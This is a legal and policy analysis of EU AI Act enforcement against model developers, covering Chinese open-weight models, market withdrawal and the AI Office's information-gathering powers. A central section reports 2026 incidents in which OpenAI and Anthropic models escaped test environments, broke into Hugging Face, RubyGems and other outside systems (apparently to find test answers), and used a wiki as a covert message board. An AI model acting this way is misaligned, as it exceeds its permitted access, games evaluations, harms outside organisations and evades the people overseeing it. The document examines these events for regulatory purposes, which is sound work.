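The Act can apply equally to all three developers in this table, but the Commission has much more leverage to enforce it against some than against others.

| Developer | How its model reaches the EU market | Representative | What the Commission can reach in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company with an Irish subsidiary | Sales to European customers | Required; the subsidiary can take the role | Staff, contracts and revenue |
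| Chinese company with an API and open weights | The API, downloads and other companies' products | Required in the tier; below it, an open-source model may be exempt | Payments from API customers, and the representative if there is one |
| Developer with no EU presence, whose weights others host | Downloads and other companies' products | The same | Little or nothing that belongs to the developer |

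The American parent company will normally be the provider, because it develops the model and releases it under its own name. Its Irish subsidiary may sign the contracts with European customers and act as its representative. Such a company has little to gain from denying that the Act applies, and can instead argue that it did enough testing or that a particular model never reached the EU market.

Developers with no EU presence are the hardest to reach. When a company uploads its model's weights to another company's repository, the European Commission treats the uploader, not the repository's operator, as the provider. A cloud company that runs the weights on European servers and sells access to them is not the provider either, since it did not develop the model. The Commission could ask the repository and cloud companies to remove the model, but this would not recall copies that people have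 already downloaded.

Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, shows how the same problems arise with a large company.

### Kimi and the other Chinese models

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and developers ranked it above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 on a blind coding leaderboard, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Moonshot released the model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Both models came out after August 2025, so the grace period for older models does not cover them unless Moonshot can present them as updates of an earlier model.

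K3 could be in the systemic-risk tier based on its training compute alone. Suppose it uses 3 per cent of its parameters, or 84 billion, for each token. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would then take 6 × (84 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12), or about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is right at the threshold. Reinforcement learning would add to the total. Only Moonshot could confirm the assumptions behind this estimate, but K3's coding results would also support designating it for its capabilities.

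Distillation could make that figure a poor guide to K3's capabilities. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models comes from capabilities extracted from American ones. However, its report advocates an American alternative, so it is not a neutral source.

If K3 is in the tier and on the EU market, Moonshot should have notified the Commission and appointed a representative, and its open licence would not excuse it. As of early December 2026, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba do not appear to have announced taking either step. This does not show that they have broken the law, because notifications go to the AI Office in private, the Commission has not published its list of models in the tier, and Article 54 does not require anyone to publish the name of a representative.

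Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first formal requests for information went to leading developers, but she did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A developer that has not signed the Code of Practice is supposed to tell the AI Office how it complies, but outsiders cannot see whether a Chinese company has done so.

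About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, had signed the EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content by August 2026. The Chinese model developers had not signed it, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). Lenovo was the only Chinese-owned signatory the article could identify. Signing is voluntary, but the Chinese developers' absence suggests that they feel less need than their American competitors to show the EU that they comply.

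Chinese developers also have to satisfy the Chinese government. The same article warned that complying with EU rules to enter the European market could conflict with China's restrictions on sending frontier model weights abroad. That risk has since eased for at least two companies. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cited Chinese state media reports that both could take their models overseas.

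DeepSeek has already contested European jurisdiction. In January 2025 it told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority disagreed and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The order could not affect copies of DeepSeek's models that Europeans were running on their own computers.

Some of the three Chinese companies are easier to reach than others. Alibaba sells cloud services in Europe and owns AliExpress, an online marketplace that the Commission already supervises under its platform rules. Moonshot has fewer visible ties to Europe, though it may be acquiring some. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported that the company wanted remote access to chips in Europe, because American export controls limit the sale of advanced chips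 to China but not their rental. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, it mainly wanted capacity for running models but also asked about training. Renting the chips would not place a model on the EU market, but it would make Moonshot dependent on European suppliers.

### Keeping models out of the EU

A developer that finds the duties too heavy can decline to offer its model in the EU. Several companies delayed or withheld products there before the duties on models began:

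- Google left the EU out when it opened its chatbot Bard to more than 180 countries in May 2023. It launched there in July, after Ireland's data protection authority had asked for more information about privacy.
- Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its coming multimodal Llama models in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Axios reported that the real issue was data protection law and the use of Europeans' data for training. Meta kept the restriction for Llama 4 in April 2025.
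- OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States and many other countries in December 2024, but did not bring it to the EU until the end of February 2025.

Privacy law was the main known reason Google and Meta held their products back from Europe, and OpenAI gave little explanation, so none of these cases shows that the AI Act's duties on models drive products away. It is hard to find a clear case since August 2025 of a developer withholding a leading model and citing those duties. The three cases do show that companies can quite easily separate the European market from the rest of the world, at least for a few months. Two of the three products eventually arrived, which suggests that their developers wanted the customers.

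In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's frontier models, and Fable 5 briefly went offline around the world, according to 虎嗅网. It was the largest known interruption of access that year. The government later lifted the controls. At the June G7 summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned about a power that could switch off access overnight. European companies took the episode as a reason to consider Chinese open-weight models, which they can run on their own hardware.

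Leaving the EU market also works less well for open-weight models than for chatbots. A company can block European users of its API, but it cannot stop people from copying published weights into Europe. Its licence can shift legal responsibility to whoever sells a product there, but the developer then loses European business customers who care about their legal position.

### Whether the size of the market makes companies comply

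The usual argument that foreign companies will comply starts with the size of the EU market, which has roughly 450 million fairly wealthy consumers. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's resulting influence on companies worldwide the *Brussels effect*. In her account, the effect requires a large market, but companies must also find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to make a separate version for Europe.

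Some duties on models meet that condition. A developer trains a model once, and if it tests whether the model can help someone make biological weapons, it can use the results in every country. The large American developers already run such tests, so complying in Europe costs them relatively little extra. But developers can easily release a model in some countries before others, as they did with Bard and Sora. A company can therefore keep its usual practices elsewhere and release the model in Europe later.

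Whether a company would rather pay a fine or leave the EU depends partly on how much of its turnover it earns there. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, 3 per cent of the total equals 15 per cent of a year's European revenue, and leaving would cost far more than paying. If it earns only 1 per cent there, the fine could reach three times its annual European revenue, and leaving may look cheaper. Small developers may have even more reason to leave, because €15 million could exceed everything they have ever earned in Europe. These comparisons assume that the Commission can collect the fine, which is doubtful if a company has no assets in the EU.

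The argument from market size is therefore strong for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and weak for a developer that gives its models away. Moonshot is in between. It can gain European users without earning much revenue from them, but that may not last. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that Chinese developers had begun to make money from the wide use of their open models. If Moonshot comes to depend on European API customers, the Commission will have more revenue to threaten.

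Some European companies also depend on Chinese models. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software, and the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92 per cent when it moved to DeepSeek-V3, according to 虎嗅网. The American committee compared the spread of Chinese models to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which small carriers kept buying after official warnings because it was cheap and worked well. Removing the equipment took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. An order against Kimi or Qwen would cost European companies more as they build these models more deeply into their products.

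## Incidents during testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, and whether the Act covers them

OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models across the EU, so the Act clearly binds both companies. In the summer of 2026, both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such tests, and the European Commission's first case against a developer may depend on the answer.

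### What happened

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure that it was testing how well the released model GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had turned off the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests and had confined the models to a computing environment without internet access. The models got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

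Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The earliest of the six dated from April, and the models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model that Anthropic did not name. The company announced this on 30 July and had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

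### The Commission's inquiry

Both companies told the European Commission about the incidents before they told the public. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Reuters report by Foo of 31 July, quoted an official who said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

The companies also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a Euronews report of 14 October. On 9 October the Scientific Panel had held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models. According to the European Commission, the experts also discussed self-improving AI and how well people can still monitor models. The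 Commission does not appear to have published their conclusions.

News reports differ on when the AI Office first asked about the incidents. 虎嗅网 linked the incidents to the first round of requests, in August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that this round went to more than 30 companies. Other reports date the questions about the incidents to October. In a third account, published in November, the news service Rapporteur reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for additional information.

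The Commission's statements explain some of the confusion. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests covered three topics. One, as Constantin reports, was security, including whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin five days later, she again listed security, along with external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models, but did not name any companies. She may therefore have been describing the August round of requests, so the speech does not confirm that the AI Office had sent separate questions about the incidents.

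According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a Commission spokesperson said in November that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

The AI Office most likely asked many developers about containment in August and had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents by mid-October. The October date comes from press reports. It is also unclear whether the November account describes the same questions or new ones.

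On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or delay until January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings.

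The AI Office could send its questions without deciding whether the Act covers the tests, but formal proceedings would make that question harder to avoid. In those proceedings, a company can see the Commission's file and comment in writing on its preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. OpenAI and Anthropic would presumably use those comments to argue that the Act does not apply.

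### The case against coverage

Zhang Ying made this argument most directly on 虎嗅网 in September. Article 3(63) excludes unreleased research models from the definition of a general-purpose AI model, and a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market, so a company appears to have no duties for a model it has never released, however dangerous. Zhang considers this a serious gap and expects lawmakers to develop a category of "quasi-provider" for companies that are still training or testing a model.

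Article 2(8) also supports this conclusion because it exempts research, testing and development that a company carries out before it places a model on the market or puts it into service. The exemption applies to the activity and not the model, so a company could argue that its earlier tests remain exempt after it releases the model. Constantin reports that the lawyers Euronews consulted relied on the research exemption to argue that the Act did not cover the two companies' tests.

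Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions" from the Act, but that rule is a poor fit for a model that accidentally escapes a test and attacks a real company. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which developers run to gather data and check compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic meant to test their models in isolation. The boundary between laboratory and real-world testing is uncertain even for ordinary products. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article about medical AI, calls it blurred and discusses simulations that use live data.

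The last exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. It has no time limit, so it could protect a research model for as long as the company uses it. The Act does not define scientific research. EU data protection law interprets the term broadly to include technological development and privately funded research, and a developer could ask a court to interpret the Act the same way.

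Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, argues for a narrower reading of the exemption. He says a company that trains a model in order to sell it has more than one purpose, so the exemption should not cover that model even while researchers are studying it. He also borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law between small experiments under controlled conditions and research that develops or improves a product. By that standard, building a model with a deliberate flaw in order to study the flaw would count as scientific research. Testing the next commercial model would not, and a test that the model escaped from would be hard to describe as controlled.

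Pistillo leaves open whether a company could claim the exemption for software it built around a commercial model for a single experiment, even if the model itself does not qualify. It might be able to, because Article 2(6) refers to AI systems *or* models. The Act's duties for models would still apply to the model.

Fining developers whenever a test goes wrong could also discourage them from testing whether their most advanced models are dangerous, which Article 55 requires. Arnold and Llerena worry that American reporting laws could similarly give companies a reason to assess risks less, if only companies that assess them have anything to report. They therefore propose minimum requirements for risk assessments.

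### The case for coverage

#### Duties over the whole lifecycle

Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model, as quoted on RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* page. The separate mention of development suggests that providers must control risks that arise before customers get the model. A recital in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, supports this reading. It says providers should evaluate their models "in particular prior to" first placing them on the market and take measures throughout the model's lifecycle.

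Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins when the large pre-training run starts, months before a typical release. Under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, a company should continue developing a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also treats the risk duties as continuous. They cover risks from building the model into an agent, if the developer can reasonably foresee that use.

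However, Pistillo points out that the lifecycle wording shows only how early the duties begin for a model the Act covers, and does not establish that the Act covers a model that never reaches the market. The guidelines and the Code cannot establish this either, because the guidelines are not binding and signing a voluntary code does not change the scope of a law.

The lifecycle wording also conflicts with Article 2(8), which exempts testing before release. Covering everything from pre-training onwards would leave that exemption with little meaning, but ignoring everything before release would undermine the expectation that providers evaluate models before releasing them. A court could reconcile the two by holding that a provider must have a sound risk assessment by the time it releases a model, but that the Act does not regulate each earlier experiment. The Commission could then use an escape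 during testing as evidence that the assessment was poor, without having to show that the test itself broke the law.

#### Models already on the market

Articles 3(63) and 2(8) both concern the period before a company places a model on the market, so neither can easily exempt a model that people in the EU could already use. GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example because OpenAI had released it before the test.

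OpenAI could reply that nobody could buy the version it tested, since the company had switched off the safety filters. But those filters are generally separate from the model, and the guidelines treat further work on a model as part of the same lifecycle. The duty to mitigate risks also covers use of the model and is not limited to use by customers.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch conclude that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. Herbosch is also a member of the Scientific Panel.

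#### Models used inside the company

Developers often use a new model themselves before they sell it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and that Anthropic used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 extensively before launch. He argues, mainly from recital 97, that such use can bring a model under the Act.

On this reasoning, a model becomes part of an AI system when a company connects it to the tools it needs for real work. The company puts that system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. Under recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. The duties on models then apply, even if no customer has used the model.

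Pistillo also argues more broadly that "placing on the market" could cover making a model available for use in the company's own business, and that the Commission's guidelines support this reading because their examples include some internal processes. He admits that this stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase and nearly erases the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

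Recital 97, like the Commission's guidelines, makes an exception for internal processes that are not essential and do not affect people's rights. The exception would probably cover a tool that summarises staff meetings, but it might not cover a model that writes much of the code for the company's next product, because the company could hardly provide that product without the model. As models take over more of a developer's work, the exception will probably cover less of their use.

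Pistillo's argument is weakest on geography, because the company must use the system *in the Union*. That condition is hard to meet if engineers in San Francisco run an internal model on American servers, but it could be met if staff in an EU office use the same model. The rule on output used in the EU does not help here, since it covers only systems.

A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it cannot override one. The Act also addresses internal use less clearly than California's SB 53, which requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. A developer could argue that the EU's legislators would have written a similar rule if they had wanted one. Pistillo replies that leaving out internal models would be perverse, because the Act could then cover a company's less capable internal systems while exempting the models most likely to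 cause large-scale harm.

### Which breaches the Commission could allege

How these arguments apply depends on what the developer had done with the model when the incident happened:

| Argument | Unreleased model under test | Released model under test | Model used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research models fall outside the definition, Article 3(63) | Strong | Fails | Weak once the model does ordinary work |
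| Testing before release is exempt, Article 2(8) | Strong | Fails, unless the model is really a new one | Weak once the company puts the model into service |
| Scientific research is exempt, Article 2(6) | Weak if the company plans to sell the model | Weak | Strong only for a model built purely for science |
| Risk duties last for the whole lifecycle | Useful if the company later releases the model | Strong | Useful only if something else brings the model under the Act |
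| The model was already on the market | Fails, unless it is a version of a released model | Strong | Fails, unless it is a version of a released model |
| Internal use counts as placing on the market, recital 97 | Useful if staff already use the model for real work | Unnecessary | Strong if the company uses it in the EU for essential work |

#### An unreleased model

The unreleased OpenAI model is a difficult case for the Commission. Even Pistillo accepts that Article 2(8) probably exempts research and testing before a company starts using a model internally. The AI Office would therefore need to find out whether OpenAI's staff were already using the model for other work. It would also want to know whether the model shared a pre-training run with one on the market, since the guidelines might then treat the two as the same model.

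If the Commission overcomes these obstacles, the most plausible charge is a failure to assess and mitigate risks from development, under Article 55(1)(b). According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The charge would be stronger if OpenAI later released the model in the EU without correcting the problems.

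OpenAI published its own investigation on 26 August. According to 虎嗅网, outside safety experts found that staff had noticed unusual communications by the models during tests in May but had let training continue. If so, the Commission could argue that OpenAI had a warning roughly two months before the attack on Hugging Face and did not reassess the risk.

#### A released model under test

The Commission's best case concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, and again the natural charge is a failure to mitigate risks under Article 55(1)(b). OpenAI ran a model with known hacking abilities, with its filters off, in an environment that did not contain it. The duty covers "possible" systemic risks, so the Commission would not have to show that the model caused a disaster. But the risks must exist at EU level, which may be why the Commission asked where the incidents had affected the EU.

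The other duties in Article 55 fit less well. OpenAI was carrying out the kind of adversarial testing that Article 55(1)(a) requires, so the Commission would have to argue that OpenAI's methods fell short of the state of the art. Article 55(1)(d) requires cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure. That wording applies more naturally to the theft of a model than to an attack by one, although weak isolation could be a fault in both cases.

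A charge of failing to report a serious incident under Article 55(1)(c) also looks weak against OpenAI, which told the AI Office before it told the public. The charge would first require proof that the break-in caused one of the harms listed in the Act, such as serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, citing the Commission's reporting template, that reporting an incident is not in itself an admission.

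Anthropic is more exposed on this point because the duty is to "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them, and the company found the April run only when it searched its records in late July. The Commission could argue that adequate monitoring would have caught it sooner. It would first have to compare the date of each run with the model's release date, because a test of Opus 4.7 before its launch would be protected like a test of any other unreleased model.

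The July disclosures also concerned conduct from before 2 August 2026, so both companies could argue that the Commission cannot fine them for it, even though the duties already applied. The Commission could avoid much of this dispute by focusing on weaknesses that continued after 2 August. Its question about how the companies have changed their practices since the incidents would help it identify those weaknesses.

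#### A model used only inside the company

Anthropic's unnamed research model may belong here, depending on what the company used it for. If Anthropic built it only to study how models behave, Article 2(6) probably exempts it. If staff also used it to develop commercial products, the exemption should not apply, and the Commission could rely on recital 97. The Commission would still have to show that Anthropic used the model in the EU, or persuade a court to accept its broader view of what counts as placing a model on the market.

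The most plausible charge would be that Anthropic failed to assess and mitigate the risks of its own *use* of the model, again under Article 55(1)(b). The Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so a signatory could hardly claim it had never considered internal use. An incident during ordinary work would support this charge better than one during a cybersecurity test. If an internal coding agent broke into another company while doing a routine task, the developer could not describe the activity as testing, so Articles 2(8) and 3(63) would give it much less protection.

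## Obtaining information from developers

Most of the evidence for any breach the Commission alleges will be in the developer's files. Developers routinely send some of this material to the AI Office, and outsiders or employees can alert the Office to problems. For anything else, the Office has to ask the developer, informally or through a formal request under Article 91.

### What developers send routinely

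The AI Office normally first learns of a model when the provider notifies it that training will exceed the compute threshold. If the provider has signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the notification also starts a timetable set out in that code.

The company must finalise its *Safety and Security Framework* within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. This document describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks in general. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. For each model, the company writes a *Model Report* explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The report describes the safeguards and their limitations, includes any available reports from outside evaluators, and outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

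The AI Office receives the Model Report by the day of release. A company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, so the Office may not see the complete safety case until customers have been using the model for three weeks. The company may redact only what national security laws require, but American and Chinese developers could redact a lot if their governments classify the results of tests for weapons or hacking capabilities.

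Signatories must update the report if something seriously undermines its reasoning. They must also send an update at least every six months for their most capable models, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace the current one.

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines for a first report:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
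|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company then updates it at least every four weeks and sends a final report with an analysis of the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).

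The Code covers more than the Act. It includes cybersecurity breaches, which are missing from the Act's definition of a serious incident, and under it a near miss can be a reason to update the Model Report. But the deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report. Anthropic found its April break-in only in late July, so even if the five-day deadline applied, it would not have started until then.

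Companies also have to decide whether an incident is reportable. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack on Hugging Face probably was not reportable, because the Act exempts testing before release. Bastians and Herbosch reach the opposite conclusion. OpenAI told the Commission anyway, but a less cooperative company could use Küsters' reading to justify not reporting.

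On 5 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived, although OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. Without that date, nobody outside OpenAI and the Commission can tell whether the company reported on time.

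### Informal dialogues

Neither side has to follow a set procedure in the AI Office's technical compliance dialogues. The Office can raise any subject, and the company can answer with a draft document or a call with its engineers.

A company does not have to take part in an informal dialogue with the Commission. The Act's fines for misleading answers apply to formal requests, so a misleading answer in an informal dialogue probably carries no fine of its own. The Commission might still use it as evidence that the company knew about a problem.

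### Complaints and whistleblowers

Article 89 lets *downstream providers*, the companies that build AI systems on somebody else's model, complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. They are well placed to notice missing documentation, because they are supposed to receive it. They know much less about how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities or protects the model's weights.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) requires the Commission to hear a complainant before closing any proceedings that result from the complaint. But complaining carries a commercial risk. Once the Commission has issued preliminary findings, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions, although they may not pass it on to their client. Anyone who voluntarily gave the Commission documents is taken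 to have agreed to this. A small software company might therefore hesitate to complain about a supplier it cannot easily replace.

The public has a separate complaint tool, but the European Commission says it covers AI *systems* that the AI Office supervises. A researcher who finds a fault in a model, or a company that a model has attacked, can still write to the AI Office, but neither has a dedicated channel unless they also build products on that model.

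People who work with a model provider can use the whistleblower tool, and the AI Office has promised to keep their reports confidential. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for such a channel in July 2025. In their statement, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they asked that it allow anonymous communication and give whistleblowers the same rights as national channels do, including response deadlines and clear rules on disclosing trade secrets.

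An employee could tell the AI Office about an incident that managers decided not to report, or about a discrepancy between a Model Report and what the company did. But most of the relevant employees work in California or China, and EU law could do little to protect them if their employer dismissed or sued them there.

### The Scientific Panel

The Commission appointed the Scientific Panel's 60 members in June 2026 for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise on classifying models, systemic risks and evaluation methods, among other things. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the rules for the panel.

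Members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission must publish their declarations of interest. At least four-fifths must be citizens of the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one country. That leaves at most 12 places for citizens of other countries, including the Americans and Britons who make up much of the field.

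The panel can prompt the AI Office to act in two ways:

- **A qualified alert.** A majority of the members, at least 31 if all 60 seats are filled, must vote for it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, test the model or order changes. If it decides to do none of these, it closes the alert.
- **A request for information.** The member leading a piece of work can ask the Commission to obtain documents from a developer under Article 91(3), with the support of at least a third of the members. The request must show that the work cannot go ahead without the documents and that it asks for no more than necessary. The AI Office again has two weeks, and must give reasons if it refuses.

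In both cases, the two weeks start only once the AI Office considers the submission complete, and it can ask for more information first.

If the request succeeds, only the lead member and up to two colleagues can see the documents. An alert based on them would therefore need the votes of at least 28 members who had not read them. The restriction protects trade secrets, but it will make the panel most effective when the evidence is already public. Members can also gather evidence by asking for hearings with outsiders, which requires the support of only three members.

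### How a formal request works

The Commission does not have to open proceedings or suspect a particular breach before it uses Article 91. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page and the 2026 implementing regulation, a request goes as follows:

1. **Structured dialogue.** The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. This is optional, so a company cannot insist on one to gain time.
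2. **The request.** The Commission can ask for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any further information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, and mention the possible fines.
3. **The deadline.** The Commission sets it, and the Act gives no minimum. A company that wants longer must explain why before the deadline passes. The Commission then considers whether the delay would harm its investigation.
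4. **The reply.** The provider or its authorised representative must answer. For a company, this means the people with legal authority to represent it. Lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for what they write.
5. **Liability.** The Commission can fine the provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply, even if the provider turns out to have complied with its other duties.

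Whether a reply is complete depends on what the Commission asked, so the wording of the request matters. If the Commission asks for all "serious incidents" since January, a company that classified a model's escape from a test environment as a near miss could leave it out and defend the answer as complete. The company would have to include the escape if the Commission asked for every case in which a model reached a system outside its test environment.

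### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that week that the requests covered security and safety, as well as copyright.

The security and safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said the AI Office mainly wanted to know how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor how models are used after release. Signatories of the Code have made specific promises on several of these points, so the AI Office can compare their replies with what they agreed to do. For example, signatories must generally give some outside evaluators free access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards.

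The copyright questions went to more than 30 developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Many of the published summaries gave little detail.

Virkkunen said that the AI Office had not written to some providers because it was already in close contact with them. Cornelißen cites a report by the news agency Agence Europe that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal talks with the Office. In mid-September the Commission still would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request.

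According to Mätzler, the AI Office titled the August letters "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can ignore a "simple" request without being fined, and the Commission needs a formal decision to compel an answer. Article 91 of the AI Act makes no such distinction, and a provider can be fined for failing to comply with a request. But Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request if a company did not answer the first, and fine the company only if it ignored the second as well. The AI Office appears to have chosen the gentler procedure, which gives an uncooperative company more time.

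### No inspections or interviews

The Commission has stronger investigative powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, than under the AI Act. Article 68 lets it interview anyone who agrees to answer questions, and Article 69 lets it inspect a large platform's premises, copy records and demand explanations of how the algorithms work. The AI Act gives it neither power over providers of general-purpose models, and the 2026 implementing regulation does not add them. The Digital Omnibus introduced inspections only for AI *systems* that the AI Office supervises.

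Inspections and interviews can reveal information that a written reply checked by the company's lawyers is unlikely to contain. Inspectors can find documents they did not know existed, such as a message from an engineer warning that a test environment was insecure. Interviews can reveal that two employees remember the same decision differently.

Inspections in the EU would reach few of the developers' laboratories, and they require some cooperation from the company being inspected. In December 2025, the Commission inspected the online marketplace Temu in Ireland without warning, under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies. According to the law firm Sorainen (2026), the Commission's preliminary view is that Temu failed to comply with several requests for information, including about its IT systems and business records.

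Interviews would be the more useful addition. The Commission could interview engineers in San Francisco by video, but it could not force anyone to take part.

### Knowing what to ask for

Without inspections, the AI Office depends on asking good questions, which requires it to follow the technology closely. In 2025, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter doubted that it could. They praised its staff but found that urgent deadlines took up all of the staff's time and that following developments at the frontier was "nobody's job". They recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

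The Code makes it easier for the AI Office to obtain information because signatories must keep detailed descriptions of each model's architecture, its evaluations and results, and its safeguards, ready for the Office to request. They must also be able to show how they reached their main decisions about risk. The Office can therefore ask for documents that it knows should exist, but it has no list of the internal messages and test logs that would show whether those documents are accurate.

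Incidents are harder to discover. OpenAI told the Commission about its break-in at Hugging Face before it told the public, but the AI Office may already have heard of it from Hugging Face, which had disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI did. The European Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that almost everything known about the incident comes from the company responsible for it. On 11 September, researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

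Outsiders could help spot omissions if they could read what developers submit, but the AI Office must not disclose confidential information. The Code requires developers to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. An independent researcher who knows that a model failed a test usually cannot check whether the developer told the AI Office.

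### Whether to start with dialogue or formal requests

The European Commission prefers to start with dialogue, which suits a small regulator that is still learning how developers work. Engineers can explain in an hour what might take weeks to establish through a written request, and companies may share problems earlier if they do not expect every answer to be used as evidence. Mätzler, who represented providers during the first year, describes the AI Office's approach as very cooperative.

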